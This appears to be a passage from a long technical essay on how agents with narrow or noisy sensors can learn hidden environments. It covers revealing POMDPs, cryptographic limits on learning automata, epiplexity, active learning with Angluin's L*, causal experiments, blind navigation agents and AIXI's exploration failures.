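### Observations that reveal enough

Suppose the lock clicks after each press if the sequence is right so far. The agent can now find the code one button at a time, with at most nine mistakes at each of the 12 positions, or 108 failed attempts in all.

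The click can be very unreliable and still help. Suppose it sounds 51% of the time when the sequence is right so far and 49% of the time when it is wrong. The agent can then test one button at one position in about 22,500 attempts, and the result will be wrong about one time in 700. Testing all ten buttons at all 12 positions takes 2.7 million attempts, far fewer than a trillion. If the difference between the two percentages were ten times smaller, the agent would need a hundred times as many attempts.

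Liu and colleagues state this as a condition on a matrix with a row for each reading and a column for each hidden state. Each entry is the probability of that reading in that state. The POMDP is "weakly revealing" if the matrix's smallest singular value is at least some positive number $\alpha$. This singular value measures how much of a difference between two sets of beliefs about the hidden state remains in the readings, in the worst case. It is 0.02 for the lock with the unreliable click and zero for the silent lock.

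A narrow sensor usually fails this test, because the matrix can't pass when hidden states outnumber possible readings. Liu and colleagues therefore extend the condition to $m$ consecutive readings. The ring of eight rooms with one lamp meets the extended condition with $m=7$, since seven readings always identify the starting room, but the ring with two lamps doesn't meet it for any $m$.

Their learning algorithm keeps a list of every model that fits the record nearly as well as the best one. It picks the model that predicts the highest reward, follows that model's best plan for one attempt, and updates the list. The agent either gets the predicted reward or gathers evidence against the model. Liu and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the number of states, readings and steps, with $1/\alpha$, and with $A^m$. In the silent lock, a mistake becomes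 visible only at the last step, so $m$ has to span the whole sequence and $A^m$ is as large as before.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, compare the best known guarantee with the number of attempts that some environments force on every learner. For $S$ states, $O$ readings and $m\ge2$, and leaving out the number of steps and logarithmic factors, the two are

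$$\frac{S^2\,O\,A^m}{(\alpha\varepsilon)^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{S\sqrt{O}\,\big(A+\sqrt{S}\big)\,A^{m-1}}{(\alpha\varepsilon)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far the learner's reward may fall short of the best possible. The expressions agree about $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, so a sensor that reveals half as much can cost four times as many attempts. If $A$ is much larger than $\sqrt S$, they also agree about the number of actions, and the remaining gap is a factor of about $S\sqrt O$.

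### Recovering the law as well

These results are about acting well, which an agent may be able to do without knowing the law. Progress on recovering the law itself is more recent. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates the number of hidden states and the probabilities of moving between them from a long record of random actions. In the tiger problem from the first section, it can recover the complete model. If several states have the same reading probabilities for every action the method uses to tell them apart, it learns only how the environment moves between groups of such states. The paper also constructs two POMDPs that have different laws but agree on every observation probability, which shows that sequential data don't always allow more than this.

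Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, give what they believe is the first guarantee of full recovery from a finite record when hidden states outnumber readings. The error after $n$ observations shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, apart from logarithmic factors, and only the names of the states remain unknown. The guarantee requires that some sequence of actions reveals the hidden state through later readings, that the agent keeps visiting every state, and that no two states have the same reading probabilities. The ring of eight fails the last condition because seven of its rooms are dark.

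Zhang and colleagues prove that some POMDPs meet all these conditions and still require a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of states. In these POMDPs, the readings before the agent reaches a state give almost no information about certain differences between states. The required number becomes polynomial if past readings must also be informative.

An agent that can measure the hidden state directly has an easier task. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) adds a measuring action to the standard model and proves that two steps are then enough to meet Liu and colleagues' condition, if the reward depends only on the part of the state that the agent always sees.

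### A four-minute record and an eleven-trillion-year search

The agent lacks data in the silent lock example, but in the next one it collects all the data it needs within minutes. A lamp turns on or off once a second, following the output of a pseudorandom generator with a 128-bit seed. The agent knows the generator's program but not the seed.

If a wrong seed matches each reading with probability one half, the expected number of wrong seeds that fit $n$ readings is about $2^{128-n}$. After 128 readings, about one wrong seed is left. After 256, which take just over four minutes, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about $3\times10^{-39}$, so the record determines the seed and therefore everything the lamp will do.

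The obvious way to find the seed is to try all $2^{128}$ possible seeds, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$. A machine that tested a billion billion seeds per second would take 11 trillion years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe, and on average would find the right one halfway through. Watching the lamp for longer would not help, because the agent already has enough readings to recognise the right seed on trying it.

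Finzi and colleagues observed this kind of exponential growth in a small experiment with rule 30, which recolours each cell in a row of black and white cells based on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They applied the rule four times to rows of 32 cells and trained a language model to predict the result with some of the starting cells hidden. The model eventually predicted as well as the visible cells allowed, but the computation this took grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the model had learned to check every possible combination of their colours.

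### Finite automata and hidden Markov models

Even very simple machines can be as hard to learn as an environment that contains a cryptographic program. A finite automaton reads a string of symbols, moves between a finite number of states, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. Kearns and Valiant proved in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1994) that an efficient method for learning finite automata from random examples would break well-known cryptographic systems, even if its predictions were only slightly better than chance.

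In their argument, the learner is an eavesdropper. In the RSA system, a user publishes two numbers, $N$ and $e$, and keeps the prime factors of $N$ secret. Anyone can encrypt a message $x$ by calculating the remainder when $x^e$ is divided by $N$. With $N=33$ and $e=3$, the message 4 becomes 31 and the message 5 becomes 26. The eavesdropper can therefore produce as many labelled examples as they like, such as "31 comes from an even number" and "26 comes from an odd number".

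Someone who knows the factors of $N$ can use a small circuit to calculate whether a message was even or odd, so the labels follow a compact rule. If an eavesdropper could learn any rule that gave the right label slightly more often than chance, they could recover whole messages, by an earlier theorem. Kearns and Valiant combine this with a way to turn a method for learning finite automata into one for learning such rules. A different kind of model would not help, because the argument holds however the learner represents what it has learned.

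For hidden Markov models, the corresponding obstacle is the noisy parity problem. The learner sees strings of random binary digits, with a label after each string. The label indicates whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even, but it is sometimes wrong. Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, explain that a hidden Markov model with only four states at each step can produce these data. The state only has to record the current digit and whether the count so far is odd or even.

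The puzzle is easy when every label is correct. Each string gives an equation, and for strings of 1,000 digits, slightly more than 1,000 equations are usually enough to find the secret positions by ordinary algebra. If one label in ten is wrong, about 2,000 strings contain enough information to determine the positions. But the algebra fails if any equation it uses is false, and the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen labels are all correct is about one in $6\times10^{45}$. Cleverer methods need fewer attempts, but computer scientists conjecture that no method solves the puzzle in polynomial time.

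Mossel and Roch also found a large class of hidden Markov models that a computer can learn in polynomial time. In this class, the matrices that take each hidden state to the next state and to its reading have determinants that are not too close to zero, which roughly means that no step merges different beliefs about the state. They point out that the result does not apply when the number of hidden states differs from the number of readings, as it usually does for an agent with a narrow sensor.

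Both obstacles apply to a learner that cannot choose its examples. Kearns and Valiant note that finite automata become learnable if the learner can choose which strings to test. The next section discusses this kind of learning.

### Which limits rest on unproved assumptions

The limits on samples are theorems, so no future discovery will open the silent lock in a thousand attempts on average. Finzi and colleagues cite a similar theorem about memory. The answer to the parity puzzle for strings of 1,000 digits would fit in 1,000 bits, but solving the puzzle by algebra takes about a million bits of memory, because the learner has to store about 1,000 equations. Ran Raz proved in 2018 that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the string length needs exponentially many examples, even if every label is correct.

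One limit on computation is also unconditional. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) considers an agent that knows the law, has some chance of seeing the true state at every step, and tries to maximize its long-run average reward. Even estimating that maximum is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm in general. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, which also has to plan, needs few samples, but they acknowledge that it needs too much computation to be practical.

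The other limits on computation depend on conjectures. The pseudorandom world requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Proving that they exist would also prove that P does not equal NP, which nobody has done. Kearns and Valiant's result depends on the difficulty of reversing RSA and related problems in number theory, which a large enough quantum computer could solve. Mossel and Roch's negative result depends on the conjecture about noisy parity.

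A conjecture about one particular system can fail suddenly. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to resist quantum computers. Its security depended on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. It had survived two years of expert review for a possible US standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that allows a much faster attack. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Leiden University, where some of HAWK's designers work, reported the finding from their side in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

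The number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$. At a billion steps per second, that shortens the search from 585 years to less than five minutes. An attack that similarly cut the strength of the 128-bit generator to 64 bits would shorten the 11-trillion-year search to 18 seconds.

Hard problems may still exist despite the attack. The computation it needs still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so keys twice as long would restore HAWK's security. The same model also improved the best attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. That version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, and the full cipher remains unbroken. The model also had HAWK's published design to study, whereas an agent behind a narrow sensor might have to discover the generator's program first. Still,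 more intelligence can sometimes make an infeasible calculation easy, although it can never make up for a shortage of data.

### Epiplexity

Shannon's entropy does not capture the difficulty of the pseudorandom world. A thousand readings from the lamp have an entropy of only 128 bits, because the seed determines them all. Finzi and colleagues propose two measures that depend on how much computing the observer can do.

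They consider every program $P$ that assigns probabilities to the possible data $X$ within a time limit $T$. The best program, $P^*$, is the one that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big].$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. For $P^*$, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data, which measures structure the observer can learn, and the second is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

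Suppose a program that treats readings from the ring of eight rooms with one lamp as flips of a biased coin is 60 bits long, and a program that describes the ring is 100 bits long. To specify 8,000 readings, the coin program needs another 4,350 bits, while the ring program needs only 3 more, for the starting room. The ring program has the smaller total, so the epiplexity is 100 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 3 bits.

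The pseudorandom lamp gives a very different result. Finzi and colleagues prove that, to an observer limited to polynomial time, a secure generator's output has almost as much entropy as coin flips and almost no epiplexity. A short program produces the whole output, but the observer can't use that program without the seed.

Many systems fall between these extremes. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict rows of cells after 48 steps of three rules. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, and made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving with more computation on rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide in complicated ways. The rule 54 data had the highest epiplexity of the three.

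An observer with less computing power may need a larger model. In another experiment with rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly learned more structure as their computation increased, presumably about the shapes and their collisions. Above a certain amount of computation, applying the rule one step at a time worked better, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply. The rule was the simplest explanation, but applying it step by step took more computation than the smaller budgets allowed.

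Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can learn, but not whether that structure is useful for a given task or matches the hidden mechanism. It is also hard to measure, because nobody can search through all programs. Finzi and colleagues instead estimate it by training neural networks, and their quicker method gives only a rough estimate. Their proof that high-epiplexity data exist assumes one-way functions, and it guarantees only an amount of epiplexity that grows with the logarithm of the data's size, much more slowly than their estimates for real data.

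### How much computation physics allows

Finzi and colleagues suggest that a short program simulating the basic laws of physics might in principle explain natural data such as text and images. They think running it would probably take more computation than any physically possible observer could do. Physics does limit how much an observer can compute, although the limits are very high.

One limit on the search is energy. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. If testing a seed erases just one bit, testing all $2^{128}$ seeds takes about $10^{18}$ joules, or roughly 1% of the world's annual electricity generation. This limit alone does not protect a 128-bit seed. Searching for a 256-bit seed would take two billion times the energy released by converting the Sun's mass to energy, yet the agent would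 need only about two more minutes of readings for the data to determine the seed. A colder computer would need less energy, and one that erased almost nothing could in principle avoid most of this energy use.

Quantum mechanics also limits speed. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about $5\times10^{50}$ operations per second. He later estimated that the observable universe could have performed no more than about $10^{120}$ operations since the Big Bang. Trying every 512-bit seed would take about $10^{154}$ operations. A quantum computer could reduce this to roughly its square root, $10^{77}$, but a 1,024-bit seed would put the search out of reach again. Yet at one reading per second, the agent would need less than 20 minutes to collect enough data to determine that seed.

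Waiting longer may not help either. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in 2004 that the accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much information any observer can ever process, because distant matter and energy move permanently out of reach.

Time runs out much sooner with the silent lock, because each attempt has to be made physically and a faster computer would not speed it up. With 18 presses instead of 12, trying every sequence at one press per second would take about 40 times the age of the universe.

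## Acting in order to see

An agent that only watches cannot tell the ring of eight rooms with lamps in rooms 1 and 5 from a ring of four rooms with one lamp. If it can also switch off the lamp in the room it is in, it can tell them apart by switching one off and moving four steps around the ring. In the ring of four, it returns to the same lamp and finds it dark, while in the ring of eight it reaches the other lamp, which is still lit.

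A new kind of action lets the agent try new sequences of actions, any of which may expose a difference between worlds that used to be equivalent. The new action can't make distinguishable worlds equivalent, because the agent can always choose not to use it. But some differences may stay hidden. For example, the agent with the switch still can't tell whether it started in room 3 or room 7, because both halves of the ring respond to switching the same way.

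### Choosing the most informative reading

In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by how much it reduces uncertainty on average. If $X$ is the unknown quantity and action $a$ leads to a reading $Y$, the expected information gain is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = H(X) - \mathbb{E}_Y\big[H(X\mid Y,a)\big],$$

which is the mutual information between $X$ and the reading. Surprise alone does not count. A screen of random static is impossible to predict, but watching it has an expected gain of zero if the static has nothing to do with $X$.

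An agent must find the first light tile on a strip of 1,024 tiles, where every tile before it is dark and every tile after it is light. Each tile is equally likely to be the first light one, so the agent needs 10 bits of information to locate it. Its sensor reads one tile at a time. If someone carries the agent along the strip from the dark end, it gains only 0.011 bits from its first reading, because the first tile is almost certain to be dark. It needs about 512 readings on average and may need 1,023.

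An agent that can choose which tiles to read starts with tile 512. If that tile is light, the light begins in the first half of the strip, and if it is dark, in the second half. Either result rules out half the possibilities, so the reading provides one bit. The agent uses each result to choose the next tile, always reading the middle of the remaining section, and after ten readings only one possibility is left. A plan fixed in advance has to include all of the first 1,023 tiles, because an agent that skipped one might not know whether the light began there or at the next tile.

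An agent that always picks the action with the highest immediate gain can miss better plans. Walking across a dark room to the light switch may teach it nothing, but makes every later reading more useful. The agent therefore has to compare whole sequences of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

### The capacity limit still applies

No strategy can guarantee to find the edge of the light in fewer than ten readings. For a one-bit sensor,

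$$I(X;Y_1,\dots,Y_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(X;Y_t\mid Y_1,\dots,Y_{t-1})\le T .$$

The agent's actions add nothing to this sum, because the agent calculates them from readings it already has. If it also tosses coins to decide what to do, the tosses carry no information about $X$.

An agent that chooses where to look can bring its actual rate closer to the capacity, much as a telegraph engineer does by designing the encoding. It may also be able to improve its sensor's conditions. If a robot moves closer to a lamp and cuts its misreadings from one in ten to one in a hundred, it gets 0.92 bits per reading instead of 0.53, but no position will give it more than one bit. For the same reason, an agent with a one-bit sensor cannot keep track of $x_{t+1}=4x_t$, whatever it chooses to measure.

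### Learning a machine by experiment

Finite automata, which Kearns and Valiant showed to be hard to learn from random examples, become much easier to learn when the learner can choose the examples. In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published L\*, an algorithm that does this with two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner chooses a sequence of inputs and asks what the machine shows after it. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete conjecture about the machine to a teacher, who either confirms it or supplies a counterexample, a sequence for which the conjecture is wrong. Every membership query begins from the machine's starting state, so the learner needs a way to reset the machine.

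The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* work through an example with a four-state machine. The machine behaves like a ring of four rooms with a lamp in room 4. The agent starts in room 1 and has two buttons, "step" and "stay".

The learner first finds that the starting room is dark and that pressing either button once leaves the learner in the dark. It conjectures a machine with a single state that is always dark. The teacher gives a counterexample of three steps, which lead to the light. The learner then looks for where its conjecture went wrong. If one step led back to the starting state, two more steps would have the same result from either room. But two steps end in the dark from the starting room and in the light from the next room. The learner therefore adds a second state and records "two more steps" as the test that separates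 it from the first.

The learner's next conjecture has two states, both dark, and the same counterexample refutes it. This time the learner finds that the room after two steps is also new, and that the test "one more step" shows this. When it applies both tests to the room after three steps, it discovers the fourth state without the teacher's help.

| Steps from the start | Reading now | After one more step | After two more steps |
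|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dark | dark | dark |
| 1 | dark | dark | light |
| 2 | dark | light | dark |
| 3 | light | dark | dark |
| 4 | dark | dark | dark |

The last row matches the first, so the fourth step leads back to the start. Pressing "stay" never changes a row. The learner conjectures a ring of four states, and the teacher confirms it. Like the epsilon-transducer, the table groups histories by the futures they lead to, but it uses a few well-chosen tests instead of the infinite list of possible futures.

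For a machine with $m$ states and $k$ buttons, the algorithm needs at most $m$ conjectures and about $m^2(1+k)+m\log_2 n$ membership queries, where $n$ is the length of the longest counterexample. With eight states, two buttons and counterexamples of up to eight presses, the formula gives 216 membership queries. Moore's guarantee for a machine of this size required about $10^{14}$ presses, although his experimenter had neither a reset button nor a teacher.

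Fisman (2018) reports in *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* that Angluin proved no algorithm can learn all automata efficiently using only one of the two kinds of query. Membership queries alone fail on machines like the silent lock. In practice, engineers often replace the teacher with a large number of test sequences, which makes the result probably, approximately correct. They have used this method to analyse bank card protocols and botnet software. An observer who has only someone else's records faces a much harder problem. Gold proved that deciding whether any automaton of a given size fits a given set of examples is NP-complete, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP.

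### Doing without a reset button

Few real environments can be reset. In *The Design and Analysis of Efficient Learning Algorithms*, Schapire (1991) compares the learner to a robot that has to discover the structure of unfamiliar surroundings by experiment. The robot cannot start over each time it tries something new.

Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, replaced the button with a sequence of actions whose readings reveal where the machine ends up. In the ring of four, two steps are enough if the learner also uses the reading from before the first step. After "dark, dark, dark" it is in room 3, after "dark, dark, light" in room 4, after "dark, light, dark" in room 1, and after "light, dark, dark" in room 2. The learner doesn't know these room numbers, but it knows that it is in the same state whenever it sees the same three readings. It can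 therefore use each of the four outcomes as a starting point and keep a separate table for each.

As *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) notes, every finite automaton without redundant states has a homing sequence. The learner has to find one for a machine it does not yet understand. Suppose it tries a one-step sequence. After the readings "dark, dark" it could be in room 2 or room 3, so a further step sometimes leads to darkness and sometimes to light. A deterministic machine would always give the same result from a single state, so the learner infers that its sequence is too short and adds the step that exposed the problem.

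Rivest and Schapire still needed a teacher for machines in general. The algorithm in *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* (Ron and Rubinfeld, 1997) needs no teacher for machines that are easy to explore, meaning those with a small cover time. The cover time is the number of random presses that gives the learner at least an even chance of visiting every state, wherever it starts. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the cover time, but the learner has to know an upper limit on the cover time beforehand. Without that limit, the learner couldn't efficiently tell a lock with a long code from a machine that does nothing.

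Ron and Rubinfeld also allow for a sensor that makes random errors. A learner that misreads one symbol in ten has only a 12% chance of reading a 20-symbol sequence correctly, so it can no longer recognise its starting points. They adapt an earlier idea, in which the learner repeats the same actions until the machine enters a cycle. The same readings then recur, so the learner can average out the errors.

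Random actions are also enough for some partially observable environments, as in the 2026 method of Shaw and colleagues. Choosing actions carefully matters most where random actions rarely reach anything new.

A machine can have a huge number of states and still be easy to learn through a one-bit sensor. One example is a ring of 20 rooms, each with its own lamp. The agent can step forwards or backwards or flip the lamp in its room, and it sees only whether that lamp is lit. The lamps have about a million possible patterns, but every experiment, however long, ends with a reading of one lamp, which the agent has flipped either an even or an odd number of times. There are therefore only 40 experiments with different results. *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, by Rivest and Schapire, calls this number the diversity of the machine. For machines whose actions can all be undone, as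 in this ring, the paper gives a learning method whose running time is polynomial in the diversity.

### Interventions and causes

Suppose two lamps, A and B, are each on half the time, and their readings agree 90% of the time. A might control B through a faulty switch, or B might control A. An agent that only watches the lamps would get the same data either way. If the agent turns A on in 20 trials, it can expect to see B lit about 18 times if A controls B, and about 10 times if B controls A.

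The computer scientist Elias Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three levels, a hierarchy they name after Judea Pearl. The first concerns what an observer sees, the second what happens when someone intervenes, and the third what would have happened if things had gone differently. They prove that for almost all causal systems, complete answers at one level do not determine all the answers at the next.

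The gap between the second and third levels limits what acting can reveal. Suppose half of all patients recover from an illness, whether or not they take a certain drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep ill everyone who would otherwise have recovered. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, and each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, no experiment can show which is true.

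Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments it takes to find all the causal connections among $N$ variables. In each experiment, the investigator sets the values of some variables at random. Randomising a variable cuts it off from its usual causes, so the experiment shows what the variable influences but not what influences it.

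An investigator who randomises one variable at a time needs $N-1$ experiments in the worst case, but one who can randomise any number at once needs only about $\log_2 N+1$. For 1,024 variables, that is 11 experiments instead of 1,023. The investigator gives each variable a different ten-digit binary number, then randomises all those whose first digit is 1 in the first experiment, all those whose second digit is 1 in the second, and so on. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so in some experiment the investigator randomises one and leaves the other alone. An eleventh experiment, with no interventions, shows which pairs have a direct connection that the first ten missed. If the investigator can randomise at most 16 variables at a time, 191 experiments are needed.

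These figures count experiments, and Eberhardt and colleagues assume that each one reveals exactly which variables are statistically independent. In practice, finding that out takes many trials, so the number of readings is larger. They also assume that there are no feedback loops or unmeasured common causes and that the investigator can observe all $N$ variables. An agent with a narrow sensor often can't observe them all, so even if it can set every variable, its main limit may be recording the results.

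### Inferring the dimension of space

A more radical experiment gives the learner no information about what its sensors and actions are. *Is there something out there?* (Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal, 2003) shows how a simulated organism with arbitrary connections could work out the dimension of the space around it. A companion paper, *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors* (Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues), applies the idea to a virtual rat's head.

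The head had two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers. The researchers scrambled these 90 signals into 300 inputs. They also gave the algorithm 300 outputs, which they scrambled into 16 controls for the position of the head, the direction of the eyes, and the pupils and eyelids. The surroundings were nine small lights.

The algorithm first made small random movements while the lights stayed still. Its inputs could change in 14 independent ways. This is two fewer than the number of controls, because closing an eyelid and narrowing a pupil both just reduce the light entering that eye. Next it kept still while the lights moved, and its inputs changed in 27 independent ways, three for each light. If no change could result from both causes, the two sets together would have covered $14+27=41$ dimensions. In fact they covered 35, so the overlap was

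$$14+27-35=6 .$$

The overlap consists of changes that either a movement of the head or a movement of the surroundings as a whole could produce. If all the lights shift left, for instance, the organism can cancel the effect by moving its head left too. A space of $d$ dimensions allows $d(d+1)/2$ independent shifts and rotations of this kind, which is three in a plane, six in ordinary space and ten in four dimensions.

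The result does not depend on how the researchers scrambled the signals, so the algorithm needs no description of its body. But Philipona and colleagues assume that the inputs reveal every change in the surroundings while the body is still. A single light meter gives only one number, so the same calculation would give $1+1-1=1$ whatever the dimension of space. An agent with such a meter would first have to combine readings from many movements into a longer list. The simulation also had no delays, and the lights had to keep moving while the head was still.

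*Discovering space* (2018) points out that an agent with overly simple sensors or limited movements may discover only part of the structure of space. If it can't move up or down, it may learn a two-dimensional version, which would still be adequate for everything it can do. *Space as an invention of biological organisms* goes further and argues that such an agent need not live in physical space at all. Any surroundings with the same compensating changes would lead it to the same idea of space, including the computer simulation in which Philipona and colleagues' virtual rat lived.

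### Finding the way without sight

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a trained agent can learn about a building from its own movements. Simulated agents in virtual copies of real houses had to reach a given destination, such as five metres north and two metres west of the start. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. Their only sensor measured how far they had moved and turned, so they had no vision, hearing or touch.

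Such an agent would learn nothing about the walls by standing still. But if it tries to move forward and its position changes less than expected, it has probably hit something. The agents had no collision sensor, but Wijmans and colleagues could tell from the agents' internal memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision.

In houses they had never visited, the agents reached their destination 95.1% of the time, about as often as an agent with a depth camera. Their paths were longer, with an efficiency of 62.9% compared with 83.0% for the agent with the camera. (An efficiency of 100% means always taking the shortest path, and failures count as zero.) The researchers also programmed a simple agent to head for the goal and follow any wall it hit, and told it each time whether to turn left or right. It always arrived, but its efficiency was 46%.

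Without memory, the blind agents almost never succeeded, and their performance kept improving until they could use about 1,000 past steps, or 89 metres of travel. To find out what the memory contained, the researchers copied it at the end of a journey into a second blind agent, trained to use such memories, and sent it over the same route. The second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, and it cut out the first agent's detours. It did equally well in the opposite direction, so the memory held more than a list of moves to repeat.

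The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area marked as open floor in both the drawn plan and the true plan by the area marked as open floor in at least one of them. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same path. The plans were rough, but they often included places the agent had not visited, such as the opposite wall of a corridor when the agent had followed one wall.

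That second wall can't have come from the readings alone. The agents and the floor-plan network had trained on many other houses, so they could fill in gaps with what houses usually look like. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in only one house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the routes and failed completely everywhere else. The agents also had an exact record of their own movement, whereas a real robot's wheels slip and the error in its estimated position builds up. Wijmans and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results would hold for a drone in a forest.

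### Eye movements

Human eyes keep making tiny movements even when we stare at a single point, and these movements help us see fine detail. In 2007 Michele Rucci and colleagues asked people to judge which way striped patterns were tilted. In some trials, the equipment moved the pattern along with the eye, so that its image stayed still on the retina. This made people worse at judging fine stripes but not coarse ones.

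In 2020 Janis Intoy and Rucci repeated the comparison with letters like those on an optician's chart. The eye movements improved acuity by at least two lines of the chart, so people could read letters about 1.4 times smaller. As the eye drifts, each light-sensitive cell passes over slightly different parts of the image, which turns fine detail into a flicker that the cell can register.

The single-pixel camera described earlier also depends on changing which light reaches its detector. If its mirrors had not moved, all 1,300 measurements would have been the same.

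### Weighing the Earth

An agent can sometimes build a device that makes a hidden quantity affect its sensor. Until 1798 nobody had a good measurement of the Earth's mass, and better records of the Moon or of falling stones would not have provided one. Their motion depends on the product of the Earth's mass and the gravitational constant $G$, which determines how strongly any two masses attract each other. If every planet and star were twice as heavy and $G$ were half as large, all the orbits would be the same.

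Henry Cavendish separated the two by measuring the attraction of a mass he could weigh. He hung a rod nearly two metres long from a thin wire, with a small lead ball at each end, and brought a 158-kilogram lead ball close to each small one. The attraction was only about one fifty-millionth of the small balls' weight. But only the wire's resistance to twisting opposed it, and with the more flexible of his wires the ends of the rod moved about four millimetres.

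He found the stiffness of the wire by timing the rod as it swung freely. Leaving out small corrections, his measurements give

$$G=\frac{2\pi^2 L r^2\theta}{M T^2},$$

where $L$ is the length of the rod, $r$ the distance between the centres of a large ball and the nearest small one, $\theta$ the angle through which the rod turned, $M$ the mass of a large ball, and $T$ the time of one complete swing. Cavendish himself gave his result as the density of the Earth, 5.48 times that of water. The modern figure is 5.51.

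Cavendish's readings came slowly because each swing of the balance took several minutes, and each reading was a position on a small scale. The balance turned a difference that had affected no earlier reading into one he could see, without increasing the capacity of his eyes. He also moved the large balls to the opposite side of the small ones and saw the rod turn the other way, as it should if the balls were the cause. He already had to know Newton's law of gravitation to design and interpret the experiment.

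### Actions that are missing or that interfere

In a linear system, an agent's pushes add the same known amount to the readings whatever the hidden state was, so pushing never makes an unobservable state observable. For example, an agent that senses only a trolley's velocity cannot learn its position by speeding it up or slowing it down. If the track ends in a buffer, however, the agent can learn the position by letting the trolley roll until it hits, because the collision makes the law of motion nonlinear. A trolley that moves at two metres per second and hits after three seconds must have started six metres from the buffer.

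Measurements can also disturb what they measure, as the button presses did in Moore's four-state machine. Cavendish watched his balance through telescopes from outside the room, partly because his body heat would have stirred the air. The 2025 paper *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* studies agents whose measurements may do harm later. For example, a health app that keeps asking people how they feel collects more information about them, but they may stop using it. The paper shows that measuring can still be worthwhile if the information improves later decisions enough.

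### Beliefs that prevent exploration

An agent may have informative actions available and never use them. It chooses actions based on what it expects to happen, and if it never tries an action, it may never find out that its expectations about that action were wrong.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this can happen to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which combines Solomonoff's learner with actions that maximise expected reward. They take any computable rule of behaviour, such as "stay in room 1", and construct a prior that gives a large weight to a world where breaking the rule leads to zero reward forever. As long as the agent obeys the rule, this world predicts the same readings as the agent's other hypotheses, so its weight never falls.

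Suppose the harsh world has a weight of 10/11 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent leaves room 1, it can expect a reward of at most $1/11$, or about 0.09, per step, even if the reward outside is the maximum under all its other hypotheses. If staying earns 0.3 per step, the agent will stay forever, even though it has unlimited computing power and gives every computable environment some weight, including the true one.

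Solomonoff's learner, which only predicts, eventually recovers from a bad choice of the universal Turing machine that defines its prior. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI, which also acts, has no such guarantee. They designed their prior to make AIXI fail, but an agent with a more reasonable prior can also stop exploring.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing at first, but from some unknown step onwards it may give 1 every time. The agent assigns a 50% probability to this never happening, and expects that if it does happen, it will probably be early. It values each step's reward 10% less than the previous step's. At the start, trying the second button is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for the first. If the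 agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the button starts giving rewards at step 150.

### Exploration that ends in a trap

One could instead require an agent to keep exploring until it performs as well as possible in any computable environment. Cohen and colleagues show that this is dangerous. They consider "asymptotically optimal" agents, whose expected future reward eventually approaches the best still available from the situation they have reached.

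An agent with a guarantee for every computable world has to keep trying everything. If it gave up on some action for good, the guarantee would fail in a computable world that matches its whole record so far but where one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. But if some course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%.

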